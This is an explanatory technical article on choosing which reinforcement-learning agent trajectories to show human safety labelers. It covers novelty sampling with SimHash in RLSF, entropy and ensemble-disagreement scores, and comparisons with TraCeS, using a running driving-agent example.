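# Choosing which agent behaviors to show human safety labelers

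## What is labeled, and why the choice of behavior matters

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that takes actions in some environment. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns each situation into an action) to earn more. Reward alone is a poor guide to safety because, although a driving agent can easily be rewarded for arriving quickly, it is hard to write down every maneuver that could hurt someone. One remedy is to have people label recorded behavior as safe or unsafe, then train a second model, the cost model, to predict their labels.

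People can watch only a small part of what an agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) collected human judgments on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment. Active learning studies how to choose that small part well. In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) describes a program learning to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. It reached 81% accuracy after 30 labels on the posts it was least certain about, compared with 73% after 30 labels on random posts. The choice matters more for safety labels, because if no labeler ever sees a certain kind of dangerous behavior, the cost model may have no basis for flagging it.

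### The training loop

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes the loop for collecting and using safety labels. The current policy produces a batch of trajectories, each of which is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A selection rule picks some of them, and a labeler marks those safe or unsafe. The cost model trains on these labels and those from earlier rounds, then predicts costs for every trajectory in the batch, including the unlabeled ones. A standard algorithm updates the policy using both reward and predicted cost, and the loop repeats. In these experiments the labeler was a script that read the true costs from the simulator, so the results show how the method works with perfect labels.

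Ordinary active learning selects from data that would exist anyway. Here the agent also influences which data exist, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Its behavior changes as it trains, and errors in the cost model influence those changes. Chirra and colleagues suspect that the policy avoids situations where the model overestimates danger, and so gathers no contrary evidence, but keeps visiting those where the model underestimates danger, so new labels correct the error. But a visit can correct the model only if the selection rule picks it for labeling.

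### Reward under a limit on cost

The formal version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. In the notation of Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, the task is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

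Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ (for a car, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles), and $a_t$ is the action, such as steering or braking. The functions $r$ and $c$ give the reward and cost of taking that action in that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over runs of the policy, and $d$ is the highest average cost allowed. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

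When nobody can write down the true cost $c$, training uses the cost model's prediction $\hat{c}$ instead. It typically maximizes reward minus a multiple of predicted cost, and raises the multiple while predicted cost exceeds the limit. Training never uses the true cost, so if $\hat{c}$ is zero for a dangerous maneuver that saves time, training pushes the policy toward that maneuver. Li and colleagues show that predicted and true cost can differ even without a gap in the labels. In a simulated robot navigation task with a limit of 20, a policy trained on a conventional cost model settled at a true cost of about 27. They trace the excess to the model underestimating rare runs with very high cost.

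### A driving agent and 500 labels

Suppose a driving agent in training has produced 10,000 trajectories. It tailgates in 180, merges badly in 20 others, and drives safely in the remaining 9,800. Nobody knows these figures in advance. The budget is 500 trajectory labels.

If the 500 trajectories are a random draw, the expected number of unsafe ones is $500 \times 200/10{,}000 = 10$, about nine with tailgating and one with a bad merge. The average hides a good deal of luck. Any given bad merge has a 95% chance of staying out of the sample, and the sample misses the merge problem entirely if all 20 stay out:

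$$P(\text{no bad merge}) = \frac{\binom{9980}{500}}{\binom{10000}{500}} = \prod_{i=0}^{19}\frac{9500-i}{10000-i} \approx 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36 .$$

The small correction $i$ appears because no trajectory can be drawn twice, so the number of bad merges follows a hypergeometric distribution. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses the same distribution to test whether a chosen set of training runs contains too many unsafe ones, based on labels for 200 random trajectories.

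So random selection misses the bad merge about 36% of the time, and about 74% of the time it finds at most one example of it. It misses tailgating about once in 10,000 attempts. Reducing the chance of missing the merge to 5% would take roughly 1,400 random labels, and reducing it to 1% would take about 2,050.

### Trajectory, segment or state

A trajectory label marks a whole drive as safe or unsafe without showing where the danger occurred. If a drive is marked unsafe because of three seconds of tailgating, the cost model has to infer which three seconds were the problem. Kaufmann and colleagues note that long recordings give a person context, while labels on single steps are much easier to learn from but tedious to supply. The usual compromise is to give one label to a segment, a contiguous piece of a trajectory. Some evidence from real people supports this. Christiano and colleagues' contractors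 compared clips of one to two seconds nearly as fast as single states, and the clip comparisons were significantly more helpful, although the contractors were judging which clip was better rather than whether either was safe.

Chirra and colleagues count a segment as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The probability that a segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities for its states. Over hundreds of steps this product approaches zero, which makes training unstable, so they instead copy the segment's label onto every state inside it. Unsafe states are always labeled correctly this way, but a safe state is labeled unsafe whenever its segment contains an unsafe one, so the resulting cost model tends to overestimate cost. For an idealized version of this model, they prove that a policy within the limit on learned cost is also within the limit on true cost. The proof assumes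 that every state has appeared in the labeled data, so the guarantee does not apply when there is a dangerous region that no labeler saw.

The best length of behavior to label depends on the hazard. The experiments used one label per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps when the danger was a robot's speed or position, and one label per state for driving and for small obstacles that a robot touches only briefly. An untrained driving policy was so unsafe that every long segment would have received the same label. One 100-step drive therefore needed 100 labels, which a script can produce effortlessly but would take a person considerable work.

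Moving a label from one unit to another is risky. A piece cut from an unsafe trajectory may be harmless, which makes its inherited label wrong. *SafeMIL* (2025) reduces this problem by averaging over large groups of pieces. The choice of unit also depends on what the labels are for. Haroon and Fleming report results on fifteen simulated tasks in which agents learned by imitating behavior already marked safe. Agents that imitated whole safe trajectories stayed within their cost limit on twelve tasks, while agents that imitated safe segments did so on two, even though every label was correct. Haroon and Fleming argue for whole trajectories because avoiding a hazard takes many steps, and finer selection can split up the maneuver.

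### Stored, live and constructed candidates

Settles distinguishes three sources of candidates for labeling. In a stored pool, the selection rule scores the whole collection and takes the best. In a live stream, candidates arrive one at a time, and the rule must keep or discard each immediately. With constructed candidates, the learning program creates the case itself. For the driving agent, these sources would be a log of past drives, the drives of the current policy, and a simulated merge with a chosen gap and speed.

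Of the methods above, Haroon and Fleming's works entirely from a stored pool. The loop of Chirra and colleagues is closer to a stream, since it applies a fixed test to each new trajectory. Li and colleagues start with a stored dataset, then label small batches of fresh trajectories while the policy trains. The fresh labels helped on the navigation task. With a cost limit of 20, the full method ended at a true cost of 18.5, while the version that used only the stored data ended at 22.7. A stored pool contains only the behavior of the policies that generated it, and a new policy may behave differently.

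Pools and streams contain only what some agent has already done. Constructing new behaviors removes that limit, and in theory it can greatly reduce error for a given number of labels. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, cite the task of separating points in a plane with a straight line. The error shrinks only polynomially in the number of labels when queries must come from a pool, but it can shrink exponentially when they are constructed. But people may not be able to answer constructed queries. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which human labelers received computer-generated handwriting, much of it hybrid shapes that matched no character. A constructed traffic scene could be just as meaningless to a labeler.

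### The ideal score and its stand-ins

Wherever the candidates come from, something has to rank them. An acquisition function is a score for the expected usefulness of a query, and the ideal one is the value of information, which Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, trace to Howard's work of 1966 in decision analysis. It measures how much better the final decision would be, on average, with the answer than without it. For a query $q$ with possible answers $y$, and labels $D$ already in hand,

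$$\mathrm{VOI}(q)=\sum_{y}P(y\mid q,D)\,\max_{\pi}U(\pi\mid D,q,y)\;-\;\max_{\pi}U(\pi\mid D),$$

where $U$ is the expected utility of using policy $\pi$, harm included. A label that could not change the choice of policy is worth nothing on this measure, however surprising it might be.

Computing each maximum in the formula takes a complete training run, so choosing one label from 10,000 candidates with two possible answers each would take 20,000 runs. The 500 best single labels are not necessarily the best set of 500, because two clips of the same tailgating maneuver are worth little more together than one alone. There are about $10^{860}$ ways to choose 500 trajectories out of 10,000. Krause and Guestrin prove that just computing the value of information, without searching for the best set, is #P-complete even in naive Bayes models, which are among the simplest probabilistic models in use.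 This puts it among the hardest counting problems. They found efficient exact methods for chain-shaped models, such as a model of one temperature sensor's readings over time, but a driving agent's cost model is not chain-shaped.

Practical methods therefore use proxies. Chirra and colleagues name the value of information as the ideal but select unfamiliar trajectories instead. Christiano and colleagues selected clips on which several reward models disagreed. They called this a crude approximation and found that it worsened results on some tasks. A third proxy is expected information gain, which is how much an answer should narrow the range of plausible reward functions. This too has no exact formula in general, and *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes estimating it by running one round of sampling inside another.

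Choosing queries greedily, one at a time, has a guarantee only when the score has a certain diminishing-returns property. Common scores lack it, according to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024). A proxy can also optimize for the wrong goal. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a rule designed to learn the reward function may query states that a good policy already avoids. For a car, such a rule could use labels to learn exactly how bad it is to drive against traffic.

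### An accurate model and no missed region

Selection has two goals, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other. One is a cost model that is accurate over the behavior the agent produces. The other is to have no missed region, meaning no set of unsafe states from which nobody ever labeled an example. Suppose the driving agent's cost model learns to recognize all 180 cases of tailgating and passes all 20 bad merges as safe. It is right about 99.8% of the trajectories and catches 90% of the unsafe ones. Most reports of accuracy would make that look like a success. (A model that called every trajectory safe would be right 98% of the time.)

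In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) measured the same split in text. They trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up about 1% of a collection of comments. The only examples of it in the starting set targeted Muslims. When they selected the comments the classifier was least confident about, the final classifier found 2% of the hate speech against other groups. Selecting comments unlike those already labeled raised this to 55%, and the overall score was not significantly different from that of the best strategy tested. On an easier task, sorting news by topic, nearly every strategy recovered the part missing from the starting set. Text classification researchers have known about this failure since 2006 and call it the missed cluster effect, according to *DEUCE* (2025).

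The two goals compete for the same 500 labels. Learning exactly how close is too close takes many labels on ordinary following distances, and these steadily improve the accuracy figure. A search for something like the bad merge uses most of its labels on odd but harmless driving, and hardly changes the accuracy figure even when it succeeds.

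## Selecting unfamiliar behavior

Novelty sampling selects behavior unlike anything the labeler has seen so far. It can be used before anyone has seen a bad merge, when nobody could write a rule to look for one. The reasoning is that a cost model is more likely to be wrong about states missing from its labels. Silcock and Löwe's work on hate speech gives some encouragement, since selecting unfamiliar comments is how they found the targets missing from their starting set.

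Chirra and colleagues built novelty sampling into their training loop, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). They wanted to find epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels would remove, with little computation. The usual method is to train several cost models and see where they disagree, which multiplies the computation needed for training. RLSF needs only one cost model and a table of counts.

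### The selection rule

Before training starts, RLSF draws a random matrix and sets up an empty table. After each batch of runs, it goes through the trajectories one at a time:

1. It converts every state in the trajectory into a short code, using a hash function called SimHash. Similar states tend to get the same code.
2. It looks up how often each code has occurred in behavior the labeler has already seen.
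3. It counts a state as novel if that number is zero, and the whole trajectory as novel if at least $e$ of its states are novel.
4. If the trajectory is novel, the labeler watches all of it and then labels each segment.
5. It adds the states from that trajectory to the table.

The table records what the labeler has seen, which can differ greatly from what the agent has done. A state that the agent has visited a million times is still novel if no query has included it.

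The inequality in step 3 of the paper's pseudocode (Algorithm 1) is reversed, so the step marks a trajectory as novel when $e$ of its states have counts above zero. Every count starts at zero, so this version would never select anything. The definition in the paper's text must therefore be the intended one.

Updating the table after every query reduces duplication. If 50 trajectories in a batch contain the same new kind of tailgating, the labeler sees the first, and the other 49 no longer count as novel unless something else in them is new. This requires following the order in the pseudocode. The paper's text instead describes gathering all the novel trajectories in a round and presenting them together. If the table changed only after that, all 50 would go to the labeler.

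Chirra and colleagues compare the threshold $e$ to an edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. A trajectory with $e$ novel states is at least $e$ edits away from everything the labeler has seen. The converse doesn't hold, because a trajectory can be many edits away without containing any novel states if it puts familiar states in a new order. For example, a car that keeps switching back and forth between two familiar lanes might never trigger a query.

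### SimHash by hand

SimHash, which *ETGL-DDPG* (2024), a paper on exploration in robot control, credits to Charikar's work of 2002, groups states by the angle between them. For a state $s$ written as a list of numbers, the code is

$$\phi(s)=\operatorname{sgn}(As)\in\{-1,1\}^{n},$$

where $A$ is the random matrix, with $n$ rows, and sgn keeps only the sign of each result. Each row defines a line through the origin (a plane or hyperplane when the state has more than two numbers), and its sign tells which side of that line the state is on. States with the same $n$ signs share a cell.

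Suppose we describe a car by its speed in meters per second and its gap in meters to the car ahead. We use three rows, with round numbers instead of random ones: $a_1=(1.2,\,-0.9)$, $a_2=(-0.5,\,0.8)$ and $a_3=(0.7,\,0.4)$.

| State (speed, gap) | $a_1\cdot s$ | $a_2\cdot s$ | $a_3\cdot s$ | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary following (30, 60) | −18 | 33 | 45 | − + + |
| Tailgating (30, 10) | 27 | −7 | 25 | + − + |
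| Creeping in a queue (3, 1) | 2.7 | −0.7 | 2.5 | + − + |

If the labeler has seen only ordinary following, tailgating has a new code, so it counts as novel. But a car creeping through a traffic jam has the same code as a car tailgating at highway speed. If the labeler sees the traffic jam first and marks it safe, the tailgating no longer counts as novel.

This happens because the third state is one tenth of the second. For any positive number $\lambda$,

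$$\phi(\lambda s)=\operatorname{sgn}(\lambda As)=\operatorname{sgn}(As)=\phi(s).$$

Multiplying a state by a positive number never changes its code, so in this example the code depends only on the gap divided by the speed, which is the time between the two cars. The first two rows sort moving cars into those less than 0.63 seconds behind, those more than 1.33 seconds behind, and those in between. The third row doesn't divide them any further, because its sign is positive whenever the speed and gap are positive.

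Real states have more numbers, and one is rarely an exact multiple of another. Units can still cause trouble. A random row gives different signs to two states at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the chance that they share a whole code is

$$P(\text{same code})=\left(1-\frac{\theta}{\pi}\right)^{n}.$$

Ordinary following and tailgating are 45 degrees apart in the table, so with 11 random rows they would share a code about 4% of the time. If the gap were measured in centimeters instead of meters, the angle would shrink to 1.4 degrees and the chance would rise to 92%. The labeler would then probably never see the tailgating, even though the driving would be identical.

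One simple fix is to rescale every measurement to a similar range, which corrects for differences in units. Another is to add a constant of similar size to every state as an extra entry. The dividing lines then no longer have to pass through the origin, so the code can reflect magnitude as well as direction. RLSF allows this kind of preprocessing, but Chirra and colleagues hashed the state without it. They had tried learned features, such as those of an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it), and found no improvement.

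### The comparison with random and entropy selection

Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with choosing trajectories at random and with choosing those with the highest average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the cost model is. They ran both alternatives on two schedules. A uniform schedule showed the labeler the same number of trajectories every round, while a decreasing schedule reduced the number in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the round. Novelty sampling needs no schedule, because the number of novel trajectories determines the number of queries.

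Novelty sampling used about 1,950 trajectory queries and did better than all four combinations of selection method and schedule, each of which had a budget of 2,000. Among those combinations, entropy selection did better than random selection, and the decreasing schedule did better than the uniform one. A second comparison used Biased Pendulum, a simulated balancing task, with about 3,600 queries for novelty sampling and 4,000 for the others. Each result is an average over only three training runs, and a script supplied the labels.

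These results are better at nearly equal budgets, but they don't measure how many labels would be saved. Random selection did worse with 2,000 labels, so it would presumably need more to catch up, which could mean 2,100 or 20,000. Measuring the saving would require rerunning random selection with larger and larger budgets until it matched.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of which trajectories the labeler saw from the effect of when the labeler saw them. The decreasing schedule's advantage suggests that timing matters, and novelty sampling followed its own schedule. A cleaner test would give random selection the same number of queries in each round as novelty sampling. Any remaining difference would then come from the choice of trajectories.

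Chirra and colleagues also tested the premise that the cost model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar behavior. After 250,000 steps of training, they divided the trajectories from the next 50,000 steps into novel and familiar ones. As they expected, the model was less accurate on the novel ones. But the test covers only one stage of training, and it scores the model against labels that were assigned to each state based on its whole trajectory. It also counts false-safe errors and false alarms together. If the extra mistakes on novel behavior were mostly false alarms, labeling that behavior would improve the model's accuracy without making the agent much safer.

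### How novelty sampling can miss a danger

Increasing the code length, $n$, makes the cells smaller, so the code separates more states. Chirra and colleagues used 11 signs for a simple robot that drives in a circle, 24 for the driving tasks and 64 for Biased Pendulum. In principle, these lengths allow between 2,048 and about $10^{19}$ codes. Far fewer are possible when the state contains few numbers, because the dividing planes all pass through the origin. With two numbers in the state, 64 rows produce 128 cells, and with four numbers they produce at most 83,456.

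Cells that are too large can make novelty sampling worse than random selection. Suppose the driving agent's 20 bad merges share their cells with 380 safe merges, and nothing else in those drives is new. The first merge the labeler sees has a 95% chance of being safe, and after that no merge counts as novel, so novelty sampling misses all 20 bad merges 95% of the time. Random selection with 500 labels misses all 20 only 36% of the time. If the cells are small enough to give bad merges their own codes, novelty sampling does better than random selection. It shows the labeler the first bad merge that has at least $e$ states with those codes, however rare bad merges are, as long as there are labels left.

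If cells are too small, nearly every trajectory counts as novel, and the rule sends nearly all of them to the labeler. No single size works everywhere. In *#Exploration* (2016), which used SimHash to reward agents for visiting rarely seen states, Tang et al. found that the best cell size depended on both the hash function and the task. A poor choice lowers the agent's score in their setting, but it may go unnoticed in safety labeling, because cells that are too large lead to fewer queries and an earlier finish, which can look like success. Finding a good size by trial and error would require a new set of labels for each attempt.

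A high threshold $e$ can also exclude brief but dangerous behavior. If $e$ is 20 and a bad merge lasts 15 steps, the merge cannot trigger a query on its own. A lower $e$ could let the merge trigger a query, but the labeler would also see more drives in which a few states are slightly odd.

#### Irrelevant novelty

A state can be unfamiliar for reasons unrelated to safety. In the driving simulator that Chirra and colleagues used, the state includes the position, heading and speed of every vehicle in the scene. A distant car in an unusual place can therefore change the code, and the labeler is shown another ordinary drive. A sensor that returned random noise could keep producing new codes until none were left.

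Tang et al. concluded that a good hash should encode information relevant to the task, and that a hash learned for a particular domain can improve results further. The relevant information is harder to identify for safety labels, because if people knew which features made behavior dangerous, they would have less need for a cost model. An autoencoder doesn't solve this problem, since it keeps whatever helps to reconstruct the state, and a large truck in the distance may take up more of the state than a small gap ahead.

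There is little direct evidence on whether unfamiliar behavior tends to be dangerous. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) used novelty as a warning signal in FormulaOne, a simulated driving task, and every run finished above its cost limit. The paper measured novelty with Random Network Distillation, which trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights and treats large errors as a sign of unfamiliar input. This version of the signal was too weak to matter, changing the effective cost limit by less than 0.005 units. The experiment also changed three components at once and did not check whether novel steps were the ones that incurred costs, so it leaves open whether novelty and danger are correlated.

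#### One visit is enough

In RLSF, once the labeler has seen one state from a cell, no other state in that cell can count as novel. Exploration methods usually discount repeat visits to a cell more gradually. Tang et al.'s bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the visit count, so the hundredth visit still gets a tenth of the first visit's bonus. *CDE* (2025) uses the same formula to encourage language models to try unusual answers.

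This is a problem if the one label is wrong. The scripted labeler makes no mistakes, but a tired person might miss a near collision, and the rule would not select that cell again. In slides about their paper, Chirra and colleagues say that feedback from real people is noisier than the synthetic feedback in their experiments.

The selection rule can also leave errors uncorrected because RLSF copies a segment's label onto every state in it. According to the slides, the method assumes that every safe state receives a safe label at least once. Suppose the labeler first sees a certain lane position during a drive that later ends in a collision. The cost model learns that the position is unsafe. An example from a safe drive would correct the mistake, but the position's count is now above zero, so the rule no longer selects for it. In practice, familiar states often get more labels anyway because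 they appear in trajectories that are novel for other reasons, but this happens less as novel trajectories become rare.

#### Danger in the action

RLSF's table counts states and ignores actions, but the same state can be safe with one action and dangerous with another. Suppose the labeler has seen a car brake ten meters from a pedestrian. If the car is later in the same state and accelerates instead, that moment has the same code, so RLSF doesn't count it as new. Chirra and colleagues tried counting pairs of states and actions, but performance got worse.

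The action often changes the state soon afterward. The accelerating car will be going faster a few steps later, and its new combination of speed and distance may be unfamiliar. Other harms change the state less. If a robot hand grips a person's wrist much too hard without moving, a state that records only positions and speeds will not look new. The published experiments could not have revealed this weakness, because their costs came from position, speed, collisions and distance to other vehicles, all of which eventually show up in the state.

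### Stopping when nothing is novel

Chirra and colleagues list automatic stopping as an advantage of the method. As the labeler sees more behavior, fewer trajectories are novel, and the queries eventually stop. They start again if the policy moves into unfamiliar states.

The rule also limits the total number of queries. Each query shows the labeler at least one new code, so with the pseudocode's order of updates, queries can never outnumber codes. An 11-sign hash therefore allows at most 2,048 trajectory queries, however long training lasts. Chirra and colleagues used a hash of that length for their circling robot and needed about 890 queries.

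Stopping means that the current policy mostly stays in cells from which the labeler has seen at least one example. The cost model may still be wrong about those cells. Larger cells cause an earlier stop without making the agent any safer, so an early stop can result from a crude hash rather than a good understanding of the agent.

A team with a fixed number of labels may run out before a rule for selecting unfamiliar behavior stops finding behavior to label. Most of what an untrained driving agent does is new to the labeler, so a team with 500 labels could use them all on early swerves and crashes and have none left when the agent learns to merge.

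### A later test and a replacement

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2025) reran RLSF's published code and proposed a different selection rule. Their cost model predicts a range of possible costs for each step, and the rule selects trajectories whose total predicted cost varies most relative to its average. The rule measures uncertainty rather than novelty. It also gives every trajectory a score, so a team that can collect only 1,000 labels can take the highest-scoring trajectories up to that limit. Low and colleagues found no straightforward way to cap the number of labels in RLSF.

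On eight simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, RLSF stayed within the limit on seven. It used between 3,244 and 15,227 labeled trajectories per task. TraCeS stayed within the limit on all eight with 1,000 labeled trajectories per task, although this sometimes lowered its reward. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, its reward was 1,657, compared with 2,798 for RLSF.

That looks like a large saving in labels, but the results at closer budgets favor RLSF:

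| Task | Method | Labeled trajectories | True cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | RLSF | 3,244 | 1.6 | 41.9 |
| PointCircle1 | TraCeS | 3,000 | 15.5 | 40.6 |
| PointCircle2 | RLSF | 3,422 | 2.6 | 39.9 |
| PointCircle2 | TraCeS | 3,000 | 22.2 | 39.9 |
| Walker2d | RLSF | 15,227 | 0.3 | 2,798 |
| Walker2d | TraCeS | 10,000 | 20.7 | 2,329 |

RLSF had a much lower cost than TraCeS on all three tasks, and an equal or higher reward. However, RLSF had an advantage because it had access to the cost limit and TraCeS did not. On Walker2d, RLSF also had 50% more labels.

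Neither set of results isolates the selection rule. The two methods use different cost models, and RLSF gathers extra runs in a separate copy of the environment to find trajectories for labeling, while TraCeS selects from the training runs themselves. Both also started with cost models trained on an existing dataset, which the label counts leave out. And a labeled trajectory in these experiments carried a safe or unsafe mark every 20 steps, so a run of 1,000 steps came with 50 marks. (A person could supply these by noting when the run first became unacceptable, because every later mark would be unsafe too.)

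Low and colleagues isolated the effect of their selection rule by replacing it with random selection and keeping everything else the same. With 1,000 labeled trajectories, random selection stayed within the cost limit on ten of twelve tasks, and their rule did so on all twelve. They did not try replacing it with novelty sampling, which would have been the most direct test of that method.

They also ran a small experiment with a human labeler, who judged whether a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, fell over within 150 steps. Each method was trained three times, using 100 labeled trajectories each time. The labeler then watched ten new attempts from each run without knowing which method had produced them. Robots trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 attempts, and those trained with RLSF in 15 of 30. With so few attempts, a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

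## Selecting behavior the cost model is unsure about

Novelty sampling ignores the cost model's predictions, so it sends the labeler an unfamiliar drive even if the model would have classified it correctly, and skips a familiar drive that the model cannot classify. Uncertainty sampling uses these predictions to pick the behavior whose label the model is least sure of. In principle, this makes each query more informative, because a label that the model could already predict adds little. The selection rule in TraCeS works this way, as does the one Settles describes for sorting baseball posts from hockey posts.

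### Entropy and margin

Suppose the cost model gives a segment probability $p$ of being unsafe. The entropy of that prediction, in bits, is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It has a maximum of 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Entropy sampling queries the segments with the highest entropy. Margin sampling queries those with the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels. When the only labels are safe and unsafe, that gap is

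$$\text{margin}(p)=|p-(1-p)|=|2p-1|.$$

With two labels, both scores depend only on how far $p$ is from 0.5, so they choose the same segments. They can differ if labelers may also answer "unclear." A segment with predicted probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% for the three labels has a smaller margin than one with 40%, 30% and 30%, but also a lower entropy, so the two scores rank these segments in opposite order.

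How a rule combines scores over a long drive can matter more than which score it uses. Chirra and colleagues compared novelty sampling with entropy sampling, which averaged the entropy over every state in a trajectory. Suppose a drive of 1,000 steps includes a 15-step merge, and the model rates each step of the merge 50% likely to be unsafe and every other step 1%. The average entropy is 0.09 bits. A drive rated at 2% throughout averages 0.14 bits, so it would go to the labeler first. Scoring each segment separately avoids averaging the merge with the rest of the drive.

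Entropy also doesn't show why a prediction is near 50%. The cost model may have too few labels on that kind of behavior, which is epistemic uncertainty. Or people may judge the same following distance differently, which is aleatoric uncertainty and would remain even with more labels. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) describes demonstrations in which a rule based on entropy alone performed badly because it kept querying points close to the decision boundary or in noisy regions.

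### Disagreement among several cost models

One way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to train several cost models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights or giving each a different random sample of the labels. Where the labels settle the matter, the models should make similar predictions. Elsewhere they are free to differ. If $M$ models predict $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with mean $\bar p$, the disagreement score of Houlsby and colleagues is

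$$D=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual models, which estimates the aleatoric part. Their difference, $D$, estimates the epistemic part. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), this split is standard in active learning.

It may not be obvious that this difference measures disagreement. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does so more directly. It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If $p_m(y)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to label $y$, the divergence of that model from the mean is

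$$\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)=\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}=-H(p_m)-\sum_y p_m(y)\log_2\bar p(y).$$

Averaging over the models replaces $p_m(y)$ in the last sum with $\bar p(y)$, which turns that sum into the entropy of the mean:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)-\sum_y\bar p(y)\log_2\bar p(y)=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)=D.$$

So $D$ is the models' average KL divergence from their mean. The equality holds only for the average. *Bayesian Active Learning By Distribution Disagreement* (2025) points out that one model's KL divergence is not the same as the entropy of the mean minus that model's entropy.

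Houlsby and colleagues derive $D$ from expected information gain. Computing that gain directly would mean updating the model for every candidate and every possible answer, whereas $D$ requires only the predictions of existing models. But $D$ equals the information gain only if those models fairly represent all the models that could fit the labels, and a handful of neural networks may not.

Here are the two scores for three states in the driving example, with four cost models:

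| State | Predicted probability of being unsafe | Entropy of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following distance that people judge differently | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unusual lane change | 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Bad merge, of a kind no labeler has seen | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.14 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the lane change and the following distance equally, but disagreement ranks the lane change far higher because labeling it would show which two models are wrong.

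Neither score picks out the bad merge. All four models learned from the same labels, which included safe merges but no bad ones, so they all wrongly predict that it is safe, with the same confidence. Labelers won't be asked about it as long as other states have higher scores. The merge is in what theorists call the region of disagreement, because some safety rule that fits every label would classify it as unsafe, but none of the four models learned such a rule. Silcock and Löwe's hate speech classifier failed in a similar way.

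Selecting behavior that reward models disagree about works better for finding more examples of a known problem than for finding a new one. Christiano and colleagues trained each of their reward models on a random resample of the labels, drawn with replacement. If 500 labels include one bad merge, each resample has a 37% chance of leaving it out. With four models, there is an 82% chance that at least one has trained on the bad merge and at least one has not. The models may then disagree about similar merges enough for more of them to be selected for labeling. If the labels include no bad merge, resampling cannot create this disagreement.

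### How far to trust the split

In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates often rise and fall together, and the epistemic estimate shrinks as models get larger. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, trace part of this shrinkage to a mathematical limit on the estimates. With a finite number of models, some combinations of the two are impossible, and when the mean prediction is confident enough, the aleatoric estimate must be the larger one.

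Suppose four cost models give a merge an average 5% chance of being unsafe. They disagree most if one predicts 20% and the others predict zero, but disagreement is then only 0.11 bits, and the aleatoric estimate is 0.18 bits. With 20 models, the same average could come from one model predicting 100% and 19 predicting zero. Disagreement would then be 0.29 bits, and the aleatoric estimate would be zero. A small ensemble therefore can't disagree much about behavior that it rates as almost certainly safe, which is where false-safe errors occur. Christensen and colleagues find that adding models reduces the problem.

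Ambiguous cases cause trouble too. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work by Tomov et al. in which existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance once the data contained real ambiguity. It recommends splitting the variance instead of the entropy. With two labels, the split is

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(p_m-\bar p)^2 .$$

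The last term is the variance of the predictions across models, which estimates the epistemic part. For the unusual lane change, 0.05 of the total 0.25 is aleatoric and 0.20 is epistemic. The bad merge still has an epistemic score of zero, as it would on any measure of disagreement, because the models' predictions for it are identical.

Disagreement is also a weak guide to where a model is wrong. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) tested classifiers that work through human-readable concepts and found a correlation of 0.29 between disagreement and prediction errors. The aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.79 with real ambiguity in the data. It also helped more to have people step in on the ambiguous concepts than where the models disagreed. For the driving team, this suggests keeping some of the cases that disagreement sampling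 discards. Collecting hundreds of labels on a disputed following distance would be a waste, but the team could look at a few examples and agree on how close is too close, which would make later labels more consistent.

### Searching for the safety boundary

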